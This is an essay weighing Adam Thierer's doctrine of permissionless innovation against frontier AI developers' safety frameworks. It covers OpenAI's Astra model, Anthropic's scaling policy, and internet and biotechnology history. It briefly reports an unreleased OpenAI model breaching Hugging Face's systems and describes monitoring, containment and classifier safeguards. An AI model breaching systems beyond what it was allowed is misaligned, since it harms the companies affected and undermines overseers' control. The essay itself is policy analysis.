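# Permissionless Innovation and the Case Against AI Safety Frameworks

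## Developers' safety frameworks and the three ways restraint can be imposed

Permissionless innovation is the doctrine that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has set it out most fully. He and others developed it as an argument against government regulation, initially of the internet. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems have written safety rules for themselves, under which they sometimes hold back their own products. Some people who want AI to advance faster now object to those rules in much the same terms as they would to a law.

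A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. They learn these abilities in training, when the company's computers adjust an enormous set of numbers (the model's weights) using huge amounts of text and other data. Because nobody programs the abilities in one at a time, the company can't tell from its design what a new model will be able to do, and has to test it. Useful abilities also tend to come with harmful ones. A model that finds security flaws in a bank's software so the bank can fix them could also help a thief break in.

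### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a frontier developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its first framework that September. Twelve developers had published similar documents by the time one edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* came out. The three that have received the most attention are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest of these versions, and the company has been rewriting it since the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

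The developer starts from a threat model, which is an account of how an AI system might contribute to a catastrophe, including who would use it, for what, and what currently stops them. From this the developer derives a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a system reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Because the threshold is based on what the system could do if misused, a system can cross it before anyone has been hurt or has even tried to cause harm.

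The next steps are testing and then safeguards. For the threshold just described, Anthropic promises to maintain several protections at once. Classifiers, which are separate programs, screen the model's traffic and block dangerous material. Trusted users can be exempted from them only through access controls. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and it guards the weights against theft because a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

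Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to *The Frontier Safety Framework*, its summary of the longer text, the company undertakes to check for them throughout a model's life and to prepare mitigation plans before a model reaches them. The sequence of threat, threshold, test and safeguard varies much less between companies than the vocabulary does.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

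OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra, in the late summer of 2026, shows the sequence in operation. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The most severe level in each is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where many of the systems are well defended, without a human directing each step. This autonomy matters because the number of expert hackers limits the number of attacks, even when tools make those experts faster, and a model that needs no expert removes that limit.

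In early August, OpenAI ran internal evaluations of its then-unreleased model Astra and gathered expert assessments. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. OpenAI did not wait for the much stronger finding that Astra had them. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence about Astra as one of two reasons for urgent work on monitoring and containing its models at every stage of training. The other was a July incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

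By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI believed that Astra did meet the threshold. It was the first model the company had placed at that level, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

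The model was released 27 days after the first public warning, even though it had crossed the threshold called Critical. Crossing such a threshold changes what the company's own rules require it to have in place before it continues, but doesn't ban it from continuing. The company also decides whether it has met those requirements.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages of a model's development and use. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, some or all of the public can use it. A model needs a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, to determine whether the protections taken together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, when OpenAI knows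 least about how a model is inclined to behave, it relies mostly on confinement and monitoring, and it now holds that frontier training should have no live access to the internet. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. OpenAI can also refuse to move a model to the next stage. By the time it wrote the paper, it was holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards.

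### Who decides at Anthropic, and on what evidence

Anthropic is more explicit about who decides. Every three to six months, its experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out what its models can do, what protections they have, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on the report and on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must both approve the decision if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models already impose much of the risk.

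Google DeepMind says less about this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's latest version, welcomes several of the changes but criticizes the thin new governance section and the continued reliance on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

Some thresholds leave a lot of room for judgment. A company can meet Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research in either of two ways. Its models could replace its whole staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress could run at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that makes further acceleration seem likely. Double means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought otherwise. Suppose computing power and algorithmic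 efficiency each triple in a normal year. The effective scale of AI training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress is one with 81-fold growth.

The definition is precise enough, but the acceleration is hard to measure. In a report of August 2026 Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the report without redactions, calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The account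 comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that shares its byline with a bot, which is some reason for care, though the article quotes the filing directly. The policy allows for such a finding, since its condition is that the company "observe or expect" the doubling. There is a case for including expectations, because by the time a speed-up appears in test results, the research behind it is already done.

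For a company that meets this threshold Anthropic has drawn up two lists. One contains its own plans: ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development which other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic checks on what its models are disposed to do, and published reports with outside review. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, and these are more demanding. They include a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry list unilaterally. If one careful developer stopped while the rest went on, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. (In earlier versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.)

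### Self-imposed policies, brokered commitments and mandates

A self-imposed policy is a restraint that a company adopts and can revise on its own, without the threat of state enforcement. For example, Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to strengthen its security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Safety frameworks began as restraints of this kind. Anthropic (2026) admits in its online log of policy changes that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its self-imposed three-month deadline. No one fined the company, which published the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months on the ground that rushed tests are worse tests.

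A brokered commitment is a formally voluntary promise that companies make at a government's request. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, for example, developers promised the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) later described the commitments as an important step in a collective effort. The pledges that AI companies gave the White House in 2023 and 2026 are also brokered commitments. A company that declines to sign breaks no law, but it does disappoint officials with whom it may have other business.

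A mandate is a restraint required by law and backed by penalties. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework shows how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, while its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

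These definitions sort restraints by their source, and the content can be identical in all three. A company might test its models for help with bioweapons because its own policy requires it, because it promised a minister, or because a statute requires it, and the test would be the same. It might well have all three reasons at once. Amodei (2026) makes this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. In the same essay he announced Anthropic's voluntary delay and called for legislation that would, in effect, make such restraint mandatory by letting regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable.

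### Control before and after the fact

Restraints also differ in their timing. Ex ante control applies before an activity is allowed to begin, and ex post control applies after harm has occurred. The rules of the road contain both. The driving test is ex ante: until you pass, you may not drive alone, however careful you would have been. The court that makes a driver pay for knocking down a cyclist acts ex post. A test can keep a hopeless driver off the road before anyone gets hurt, but every competent learner has to wait for an examiner too. Liability leaves the competent learner alone, and reaches the cyclist only once the leg is broken. (The prospect of paying may of course make people drive better in the meantime.)

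Safety frameworks are largely ex ante. A company that adopts one tests its model and adds safeguards before releasing it, and before anyone has misused it. But a company can also restrain itself ex post, as OpenAI did when it restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face breach. Laws can also take either form. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block a model, which would be ex ante, while a rule that made developers pay for the damage their models cause would be ex post. Whether a restraint is self-imposed is therefore a separate question from whether it applies before or after harm occurs.

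Advocates of permissionless innovation prefer ex post remedies to ex ante ones. When they made their case, the ex ante restraint they had in mind was a mandate that inventors get an official's permission before trying anything. Anthropic needed no official's permission to start training its next model in November 2026, but it chose to wait six weeks. Suppose a regulator had ordered the same wait for the same model on the same grounds. The doctrine supplies many arguments against such an order. Which of them, if any, also count against the company's choice?

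## What permissionless innovation means and what it asserts

People who have used the phrase "permissionless innovation" have not all meant the same permission. Whether the doctrine counts against a company's own decision to wait depends partly on whose permission is meant.

### Whose permission

The idea is older than the phrase "permissionless innovation." Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and rear admiral in the US Navy, said that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. In a 2017 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Thierer calls this probably the most concise statement of the idea he has heard. He adds that Hopper doesn't appear to have used the phrase itself, and that she wasn't necessarily talking about government. She could equally have meant permission from businesses, bosses or teachers.

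Internet engineers who spoke of "permissionless innovation" were concerned about needing permission from internet service providers. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, quotes Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who used the phrase in 2009 to defend net neutrality, the principle that companies that own networks must carry everyone's traffic on equal terms. Cerf argued that many successful firms had put their services online without negotiating special arrangements with these providers, and that future innovators needed the same opportunity. He wanted a government rule to preserve that opportunity, so in his sense of the phrase, a mandate can protect permissionless innovation.

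Manne thought this was a misuse, and he found the same misuse among people who resented having to ask copyright holders before building on their work. He replied that nearly all commerce requires somebody's agreement, and that nobody complains about needing a landlord's "permission" to rent space. He thought the phrase should cover only government permission, though he allowed that permission might be a problem when a true monopolist demands it. After someone told him that Cerf had coined the phrase with private gatekeepers in mind, Manne added an update conceding that his own version was the "bastardized" one, but he kept it. Thierer could not establish who used the phrase first.

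Thierer's usage is the same as Manne's. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the revised edition of a 2014 book, Thierer (2016) says that innovation policy depends on "the permission question," which is whether inventors must seek approval from public officials before they develop and deploy their inventions. He also argued for the doctrine in September 2015 on the podcast of a16z, a venture capital firm, according to Technology Liberation Front's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016).

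A safety framework involves several kinds of permission. A team at Anthropic that wants to release a model needs its superiors' approval, which is the kind of obstacle Hopper's remark was about. A biologist whose questions Anthropic's classifiers block has to obtain trusted access, which is closer to Cerf's complaint. Neither case involves a public official, so neither raises Thierer's question about permission. Anyone who says that safety frameworks violate permissionless innovation therefore has to specify which sense of permission they mean. If they mean Cerf's, they also have to answer Manne's point about the landlord.

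### The argument in premises

Thierer's definition extends the default of freedom to new business models as well as technologies, and adds that, short of a compelling case of serious harm, "problems, if any develop, can be addressed later". He repeated this definition in the 2017 essay and followed it with five claims that the doctrine makes. Two of them, about the value of innovation and of trial and error, describe how the world works. The other three are recommendations. Getting from the descriptions to the recommendations takes two more premises, and the book supplies both. The whole argument then runs as follows:

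1. Technological innovation is the most important determinant of long-term human well-being.
2. People learn valuable things about a technology by trying it, making mistakes and adapting.
3. Restrictions based on fear of worst cases make innovation, and this kind of learning, less likely.
4. When new technologies do cause problems, people usually find ways to adapt.
5. So constraints on innovation should be a last resort.
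6. Evidence of concrete potential harm can justify a constraint, but worst-case hypotheticals can't.
7. Where a constraint is justified, a flexible, bottom-up, ex post one is almost always better than a rigid, top-down, ex ante one.

Lines 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 are the claims from 2017, and lines 3 and 4 come from the book. Much of the argument depends on line 4, because people can only use what they learn from trial and error if they can recover from their errors.

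Lines 1, 2 and 4 don't specify who imposes a restriction. Thierer wrote line 3 about public policy, but a company that shelves a product out of fear also loses what it would have learned from the product. To that extent, the argument applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. It applies much less strongly than it would to a law, because a law can stop every developer at once and Anthropic's delay left its rivals free to keep experimenting.

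Line 7 treats three separate contrasts as one. A safety framework is ex ante, which counts against it, but it is also bottom-up, and a company can revise it far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Thierer himself lists "voluntary self-regulation" among the measures that are almost always superior to regulatory edicts, along with education, social pressure and the enforcement of existing law. He also warns against turning every sensible ethical principle or industry practice into a legal requirement, which implies that he thinks some industry practices are sensible.

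More recently, Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thierer's book and defends relying on existing law, a position he calls "a defense of doing less". Dickinson argues that fraud is still fraud when someone commits it with an AI system, and that the general law of torts, contracts and crimes can deal with most of what new technologies bring. He opposes new statutes and wants to keep old principles, including freedom of contract, which a company relies on when it sets the terms on which others may use its model.

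### The burden of proof

Thierer says the doctrine shifts the burden of proof to the opponents of technological change. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears the burden then loses. Suppose a company tests a new model and still isn't sure whether it could help someone attack a power grid. If the burden lies on those who want restraint, the company may release the model, since nobody has made a compelling case against it. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as requiring developers to hold back an invention until they can prove it won't cause any harm. Under that rule, the company couldn't release the model on the same test results.

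OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 was closer to the second rule, since the company acted when it knew only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Thierer would not let a government stop the model on that basis, because an outside critic who offered the same grounds would fall well short of a compelling case.

There is nothing inconsistent in accepting both standards. Thierer places the burden on "those who favor precautionary regulation", people who want to stop somebody else. Someone who gets out of bed to check that the gas is off doesn't owe anyone proof of a leak. The burden of proof protects a person from interference by others, and a company that restrains itself has not interfered with itself in the relevant sense. (Its shareholders and customers may have complaints of their own.)

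Thierer also asks for a rigorous benefit-cost analysis before anyone curtails the freedom to experiment. This can conflict with line 6. A benefit-cost analysis multiplies each harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand lives. An instruction to disregard worst-case hypotheticals might exclude that risk from the analysis. Perhaps Thierer only means that someone must produce evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure before it is included. That is reasonable, but such evidence is hard to get for a technology that nobody has used yet.

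### The exception, and a model that helps make a pathogen

The doctrine has always allowed exceptions. In the book, Thierer accepts that "a dose of precautionary policy" may sometimes be necessary. He is more specific in *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, an interview from about 2025 with the R Street Institute, the think tank where he is a senior fellow. He says there are stronger grounds for some variant of the precautionary principle when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

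Suppose a company finds that its new model may be able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Three of the conditions look easy to meet. Mass illness is tangible, while a loss of privacy or dignity may not be. It is irreversible for those who die, and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop a pathogen that had already been released. If the pathogen spreads widely, the harm is catastrophic.

It is less clear whether the harm would be immediate. The novice would still have to obtain materials and do weeks or months of laboratory work, so the harm wouldn't directly follow the model's release. But "immediate" might instead mean that the damage would follow the first sign of trouble too quickly for anyone to intervene. A pathogen that spreads before doctors identify it could meet the condition in that sense.

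The remaining condition, high probability, depends on whether one considers a single user or the whole release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 million people use the model, that one in ten million of them tries to make a pathogen with its help, and that each of these has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding because of that help. The probability that a randomly chosen user causes a disaster is one in a billion. But 50 people will try, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If each person's chance of success is one in a thousand instead, the figure drops to about 5 per cent. Releasing a model can therefore be quite dangerous even though almost every use of it is harmless, and the risk depends heavily on a success rate that nobody can safely measure by letting people try.

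Thierer joins the five conditions with "and", which suggests that all of them must hold. But he says only that the grounds for precaution are higher when all five hold, which leaves open whether four might be enough. His definition of the doctrine is looser, since it requires a compelling case of serious harm but leaves out immediacy and irreversibility. A model with a 5 per cent chance of causing an epidemic might meet the definition's standard but not all five conditions.

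The stricter reading of the exception also fits badly with the argument that the exception qualifies. Irreversible and catastrophic harms are exceptions because line 4 fails for them and there may be no chance to address the problem later. Immediacy matters for a similar reason, because it leaves people no time to adapt. None of this requires a harm to be highly probable. An epidemic that had a 5 per cent chance of happening is just as hard to undo if it happens. Probability should affect how much people are willing to give up to avoid a harm, but that is a reason to weigh it against the other conditions, not to make it a separate requirement.

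The interview distinguishes harmful technologies, such as weaponized robots, from tools that only introduce new risks. A general-purpose AI model doesn't clearly fit either category. It is usually a tool, but the same model might explain vaccines to a thousand students and help one person do something terrible.

Thierer does not say in the interview who should decide whether the conditions hold. Legislators and officials decide whether to pass a law, and the burden of proof gives them a reason to hesitate. A developer deciding about its own unreleased model has to judge for itself. It usually has the best access to the test results, but it also stands to lose revenue if it finds that the conditions are met. Demanding conditions protect a company from overanxious officials, but they would mostly give the company excuses not to restrict itself if it used them to govern its own conduct.

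### From driverless cars to frontier models

From 2017 onwards, Thierer and his co-authors applied the doctrine directly to AI. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he and one co-author argued that AI should largely fall under permissionless innovation because excessive caution would cost lives. Their main example was driverless cars. Human drivers killed about 40,000 people on American roads in 2016, and autonomous vehicles could reduce deaths by up to 90 per cent. A model from the Mercatus Center, Thierer's employer when he wrote the book, suggested that a 5 per cent regulatory delay could lead to 15,500 additional deaths, and a 25 per cent delay to 112,400.

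The example suits the argument well because car crashes happen one at a time, the manufacturer can learn from each one, and the lives lost and saved can go into the same sum. Line 4 is most plausible here. The article was also about the AI of its day, such as software that turned restaurant photographs into searchable data, and it treated self-directing AI as still far away. It accepted that "killer robots" and other existential threats might warrant stricter control, but set them aside because most applications were nothing like that. A frontier model that can find and exploit unknown security holes is much harder to class with the harmless applications.

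Their ten recommendations to regulators included relying on the common law, waiting for insurance markets to respond, and adopting targeted legal measures for "truly hard problems". Another was to push for industry self-regulation and best practices, which are roughly the same kind of thing as a safety framework.

By the time of the R Street interview, the volume of proposed legislation had alarmed Thierer. He counted 820 AI bills pending in the United States and said he had never seen such interest in regulating a technology preemptively. He called attempts to limit computing power a "war on computation", compared them to the overregulation of nuclear energy, and denied that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. This last point is an objection to rules that use computing power as a proxy for danger, but it applies less to capability thresholds, which rest on tests of the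 system itself. Thierer also criticized what AI companies ask of the state, saying they might be using the law to dig a "regulatory moat" against competitors.

His targets in 2026 were similar. In August he spoke with Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, and Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* summarises their discussion. Employees at several leading AI companies had been calling for more government and international oversight, and the three discussed who should decide when a model is safe enough to reach the market. They also considered whether existing law and liability could handle the harms without giving governments broad authority over releases, and whether too much regulation before release would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

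In September, Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that directly opposes permissionless innovation. According to R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, the bill would pause AI development for an indeterminate period, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

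The informal national-security review of new models is a less clear-cut target. In Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles* (2026), James Pethokoukis credits Thierer with explaining how this review can delay a release with little public explanation or transparent process. The delay doesn't require a statute, and the company may appear to have chosen it, but the complaint is still about what officials do. Using these writings to criticize a delay that Anthropic chose for itself means extending them beyond the cases Thierer discusses.

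### Is the term empty, or ideological?

Thierer concedes that advocates of permissionless innovation don't always define it precisely. He wrote in 2017 that most use it as shorthand for giving innovators "a bit more breathing room" or not rushing to regulate. Almost anyone could agree to that, including many who favour quite a lot of regulation. Michael Munger, an admirer, called permissionless innovation the most important concept in political economy, but he also called it a "fuzzy idea" in the title of the same essay.

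In *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy*, Rosner and Bakir (2021) argue that some policymakers in the United States and Britain have come to present precaution as little better than luddism in order to advance a neoliberal and libertarian agenda. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, a summary of their white paper, calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one and offers the European Union's draft AI rules as a counterexample. The draft banned some systems, including certain kinds of social scoring, but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk systems, an approach that Thierer's followers ought to support.

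The accusation about motives doesn't settle much, since a libertarian may have a sound argument. The charge of caricature is more damaging. Thierer's version of the precautionary principle requires developers to prove that an invention will do no harm, even to "cultural norms" or "traditions", and few inventions could meet that standard. He partly concedes the point in the 2017 essay, where he says that the principle is not always as rigid as its critics suggest and comes in as many flavours as ice cream. If precaution can vary in strictness and permissionless innovation allows exceptions, the two positions can lead to the same recommendation in many cases. They still differ over the default, but the difference is smaller than talk of a clash of visions suggests.

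In *Permissionless Innovation*, Goldfus objects to the doctrine's ends, arguing that innovation is a means to economic growth and that growth is itself only a means to a happy and flourishing life, which it may or may not bring. Thierer had claimed a consensus among economists, political scientists and historians that innovation is the main source of long-term growth and rising living standards. Line 1 makes the stronger claim that innovation is the main source of human well-being, which a consensus about growth doesn't establish. Goldfus also points out that a technology's effects may take years to show, as with online tracking, while further innovations arrive before anyone has understood the last one. Where that happens, the learning in line 2 comes late, and the experiment may be part of everyday life by the time anyone knows its results.

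Thierer himself admits that neither the advocates of precaution nor those of permissionless innovation have produced a widely shared definition of technological harm. Yet his default of allowing innovation gives way to a compelling case of "serious harm", so two people can accept the whole doctrine and still disagree about whether a particular model should go ahead. He concluded that governance would have to rely on soft law, meaning codes, standards and pledges that guide conduct without being directly enforceable. A developer doesn't need a general theory of technological harm to write a capability threshold. Anthropic, for example, can decide without one that helping a science graduate build a chemical weapon is a harm.

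## The record in internet and biotechnology policy

Advocates of permissionless innovation point to the success of the internet, which the United States regulated lightly and came to dominate. They cite biotechnology as a warning, since Europe strictly regulated genetically modified crops and now grows very few of them. The best-known case of researchers halting their own work because they thought it might be dangerous also comes from biotechnology.

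### Section 230 and the 1997 Framework

In the mid-1990s the investment firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, an early online service, over a user's post on one of its bulletin boards. American law had long held publishers liable for what they printed, but bookshops only if they knew about the offending material and kept selling it. Prodigy had advertised that it exercised editorial control, so in 1995 a New York court classed it as a publisher. Chander (2014) points out in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* that the court could see the perverse result that a service that removed nothing would be safer than one that tried to keep its boards clean.

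Congress reversed the ruling the next year. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and a service doesn't become liable by removing objectionable material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the section even more broadly, holding that a service keeps its immunity even after someone has told it that a post is defamatory. The section doesn't cover intellectual property claims. Chander illustrates the change with the case of *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine that had to pay millions of dollars over a printed advertisement that led to a murder. An online newspaper would not have been liable for the same advertisement.

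The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, emphasises that Section 230 removed a legal penalty for moderating content. So the most celebrated permissive internet law partly protected companies that policed their own platforms.

The other founding document is *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a July 1997 policy paper in which the Clinton White House set out five principles. The private sector should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where government had to act, it should provide a simple and predictable legal environment. It should also recognise that the internet differed from telephones and television, and should work for consistent rules across borders. In a memorandum printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles. The paper was less hands-off than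 its reputation suggests. It called for strong copyright treaties and acknowledged that the market and self-regulation might not be enough to keep electronic payments safe, though for the time being it favoured monitoring payment experiments case by case.

Advocates of permissionless innovation prefer remedies after harm occurs, and in his 2025 testimony to Congress Thierer listed the common law and product liability law among the existing tools against harms from AI. Section 230 fits this position awkwardly because it took away a remedy that injured people would otherwise have had. Chander calls the laws of the period a "cobbled industrial policy" and likens them to the way American judges bent liability rules in favour of nineteenth-century industry. Any lesson from the internet's success therefore applies to freedom from prior permission combined with a partial exemption from liability.

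### Does the law explain the American lead?

Thierer told Congress that the internet was "born free" in America, and that Europe had "decimated" its own technology sector with regulation. He cited official figures showing that the American digital economy produced over $4 trillion of gross output and supported 8.9 million jobs in 2022. McGarry (2025) adds in *The Consequences of Europe's Tech-Policy Overreaches* that 18 of the world's 25 largest technology companies are American and two are European. These figures are evidence of a gap between the American and European technology sectors, but they can't be used to determine its cause.

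Chander supplies a mechanism. He asks the reader to imagine a venture capital firm in about 2005, deciding whether to invest in a site where millions of people share text, photos and videos. If a court could hold the site responsible for what they post, damages might swallow the whole investment, and even an injunction might force it to hire more moderators than it could ever afford. American law removed much of that fear. European, Japanese and South Korean law left more of it in place. Google and Yahoo were so worried that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal that they kept their search servers outside Japan. (Google helped fund Chander's research, which he discloses.)

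Chander's best paired example is eBay. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay in the United States over counterfeits that its users were selling, and largely lost. L'Oréal made a similar complaint in Europe, where the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that eBay would lose its immunity if it had played an active enough role to know about or control the listings. But both were trademark cases, which Section 230 doesn't cover, so they support Chander's general thesis about American law but not the claim about Section 230. By 2011, eBay had also been a large company for a decade. The dates are a problem for the broader argument too, because Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Congress passed Section 230, though Google, Facebook and YouTube came after.

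Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, disputes the whole explanation, arguing that Europe hardly regulated the digital economy before 2010. The main exceptions were a 1995 data protection directive, milder than the later rules, and the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000, which she says closely resembled Section 230. EU DisinfoLab (2026) likewise says the directive's drafters deliberately borrowed from the American law. Chander replies, in effect, that the directive gave weaker protection. It protected hosts only while they didn't know about the illegal content, it left out search engines, and it let national courts issue injunctions more freely. Those differences would matter to a cautious investor, but it is harder to believe that they explain why Europe has no equivalent of Google.

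Bradford has four rival explanations, of which the most important may be funding. Between 1991 and 2000, institutional investors such as pension funds provided between 56 and 76 per cent of venture capital in the United States, but only 13 to 34 per cent in Europe, where start-ups depended more on banks, which dislike risky ventures. The second explanation is market size. An American start-up could sell to the whole country in one language, while a European one faced 24 official languages and a different set of national rules at each border. As late as 2015, only 4 per cent of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another member state. The other two explanations are immigration policy, which brought foreign talent to America, and bankruptcy law. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarises her argument that European bankruptcy law favours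 creditors and makes failure expensive for founders.

Some of this could support Thierer's argument. American pension funds invested heavily in start-ups because regulators relaxed the limits on their investments in the late 1970s, which by some estimates increased venture capital funding tenfold. That was also deregulation, though of pension funds rather than technology. Bradford and Thierer also both dislike fragmented rules. She thinks one strict European law may be better for companies than 27 different ones, and he wants Congress to stop the American states from passing hundreds of separate AI laws.

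The internet also began with public money, because it grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Pentagon funded. When the columnist Gordon Crovitz called it an urban legend that the government launched the internet, Scientific American's *Yes, Government Researchers Really Did Invent the Internet* answered that he had misunderstood both the history and the technology. As Simon recounts in the Wilson Quarterly, Al Gore still wanted the federal government to build the next generation of networks in December 1992, less than five years before the Framework credited private companies with the internet's growth. Defence procurement mattered even earlier. According to John Tilton's 1971 history of the semiconductor industry, military buyers took all the integrated circuits that American firms sold in 1962 and still took 37 per cent in 1968, which gave the firms a market while their chips were too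 expensive for anyone else.

Langlois (2015), in *The Internet as Collective Invention*, thinks the government's role can be overstated. He grants that government influenced the internet in many ways, but describes those influences as uncoordinated and the internet's development as largely spontaneous. Public research is also a poor explanation for the gap between the United States and Europe, since CERN, a publicly funded laboratory in Geneva, developed the web, but American companies made most of the money from it.

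These causes are hard to separate, because there was only one internet boom and the United States had all the advantages at once. South Korea offers a partial test. In 2009 its supreme court held several web portals liable for defamatory posts, and ruled that they had to act against obviously slanderous material even if the victim hadn't complained. Yet one of those portals, Naver, remained the country's leading search engine for years, ahead of Google, though it must have helped that few foreign firms served Korean speakers well. Permissive law probably did help American companies that hosted other people's material grow faster, but the evidence doesn't come close to showing that regulation decimated Europe's.

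The success also caused harm. Chander himself says there was "a price to be paid," in lost privacy and in injuries with no one to sue. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) accepts that Section 230 made the modern internet possible, but blames the same immunity for letting platforms spread disinformation and endanger children's mental health. Under the doctrine, people were supposed to deal with problems as they arose. On this record, they can be slow to do so, partly because by the time the problems are clear, the companies are rich and the public depends on them.

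### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. They most often used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg didn't know, and he postponed the experiment.

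Within two years other researchers had made the splicing much easier, and Berg's caution alone was no longer enough. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would combine the DNA of animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were worried about potential hazards and had little evidence of real ones. They had no power to enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have observed it almost everywhere.

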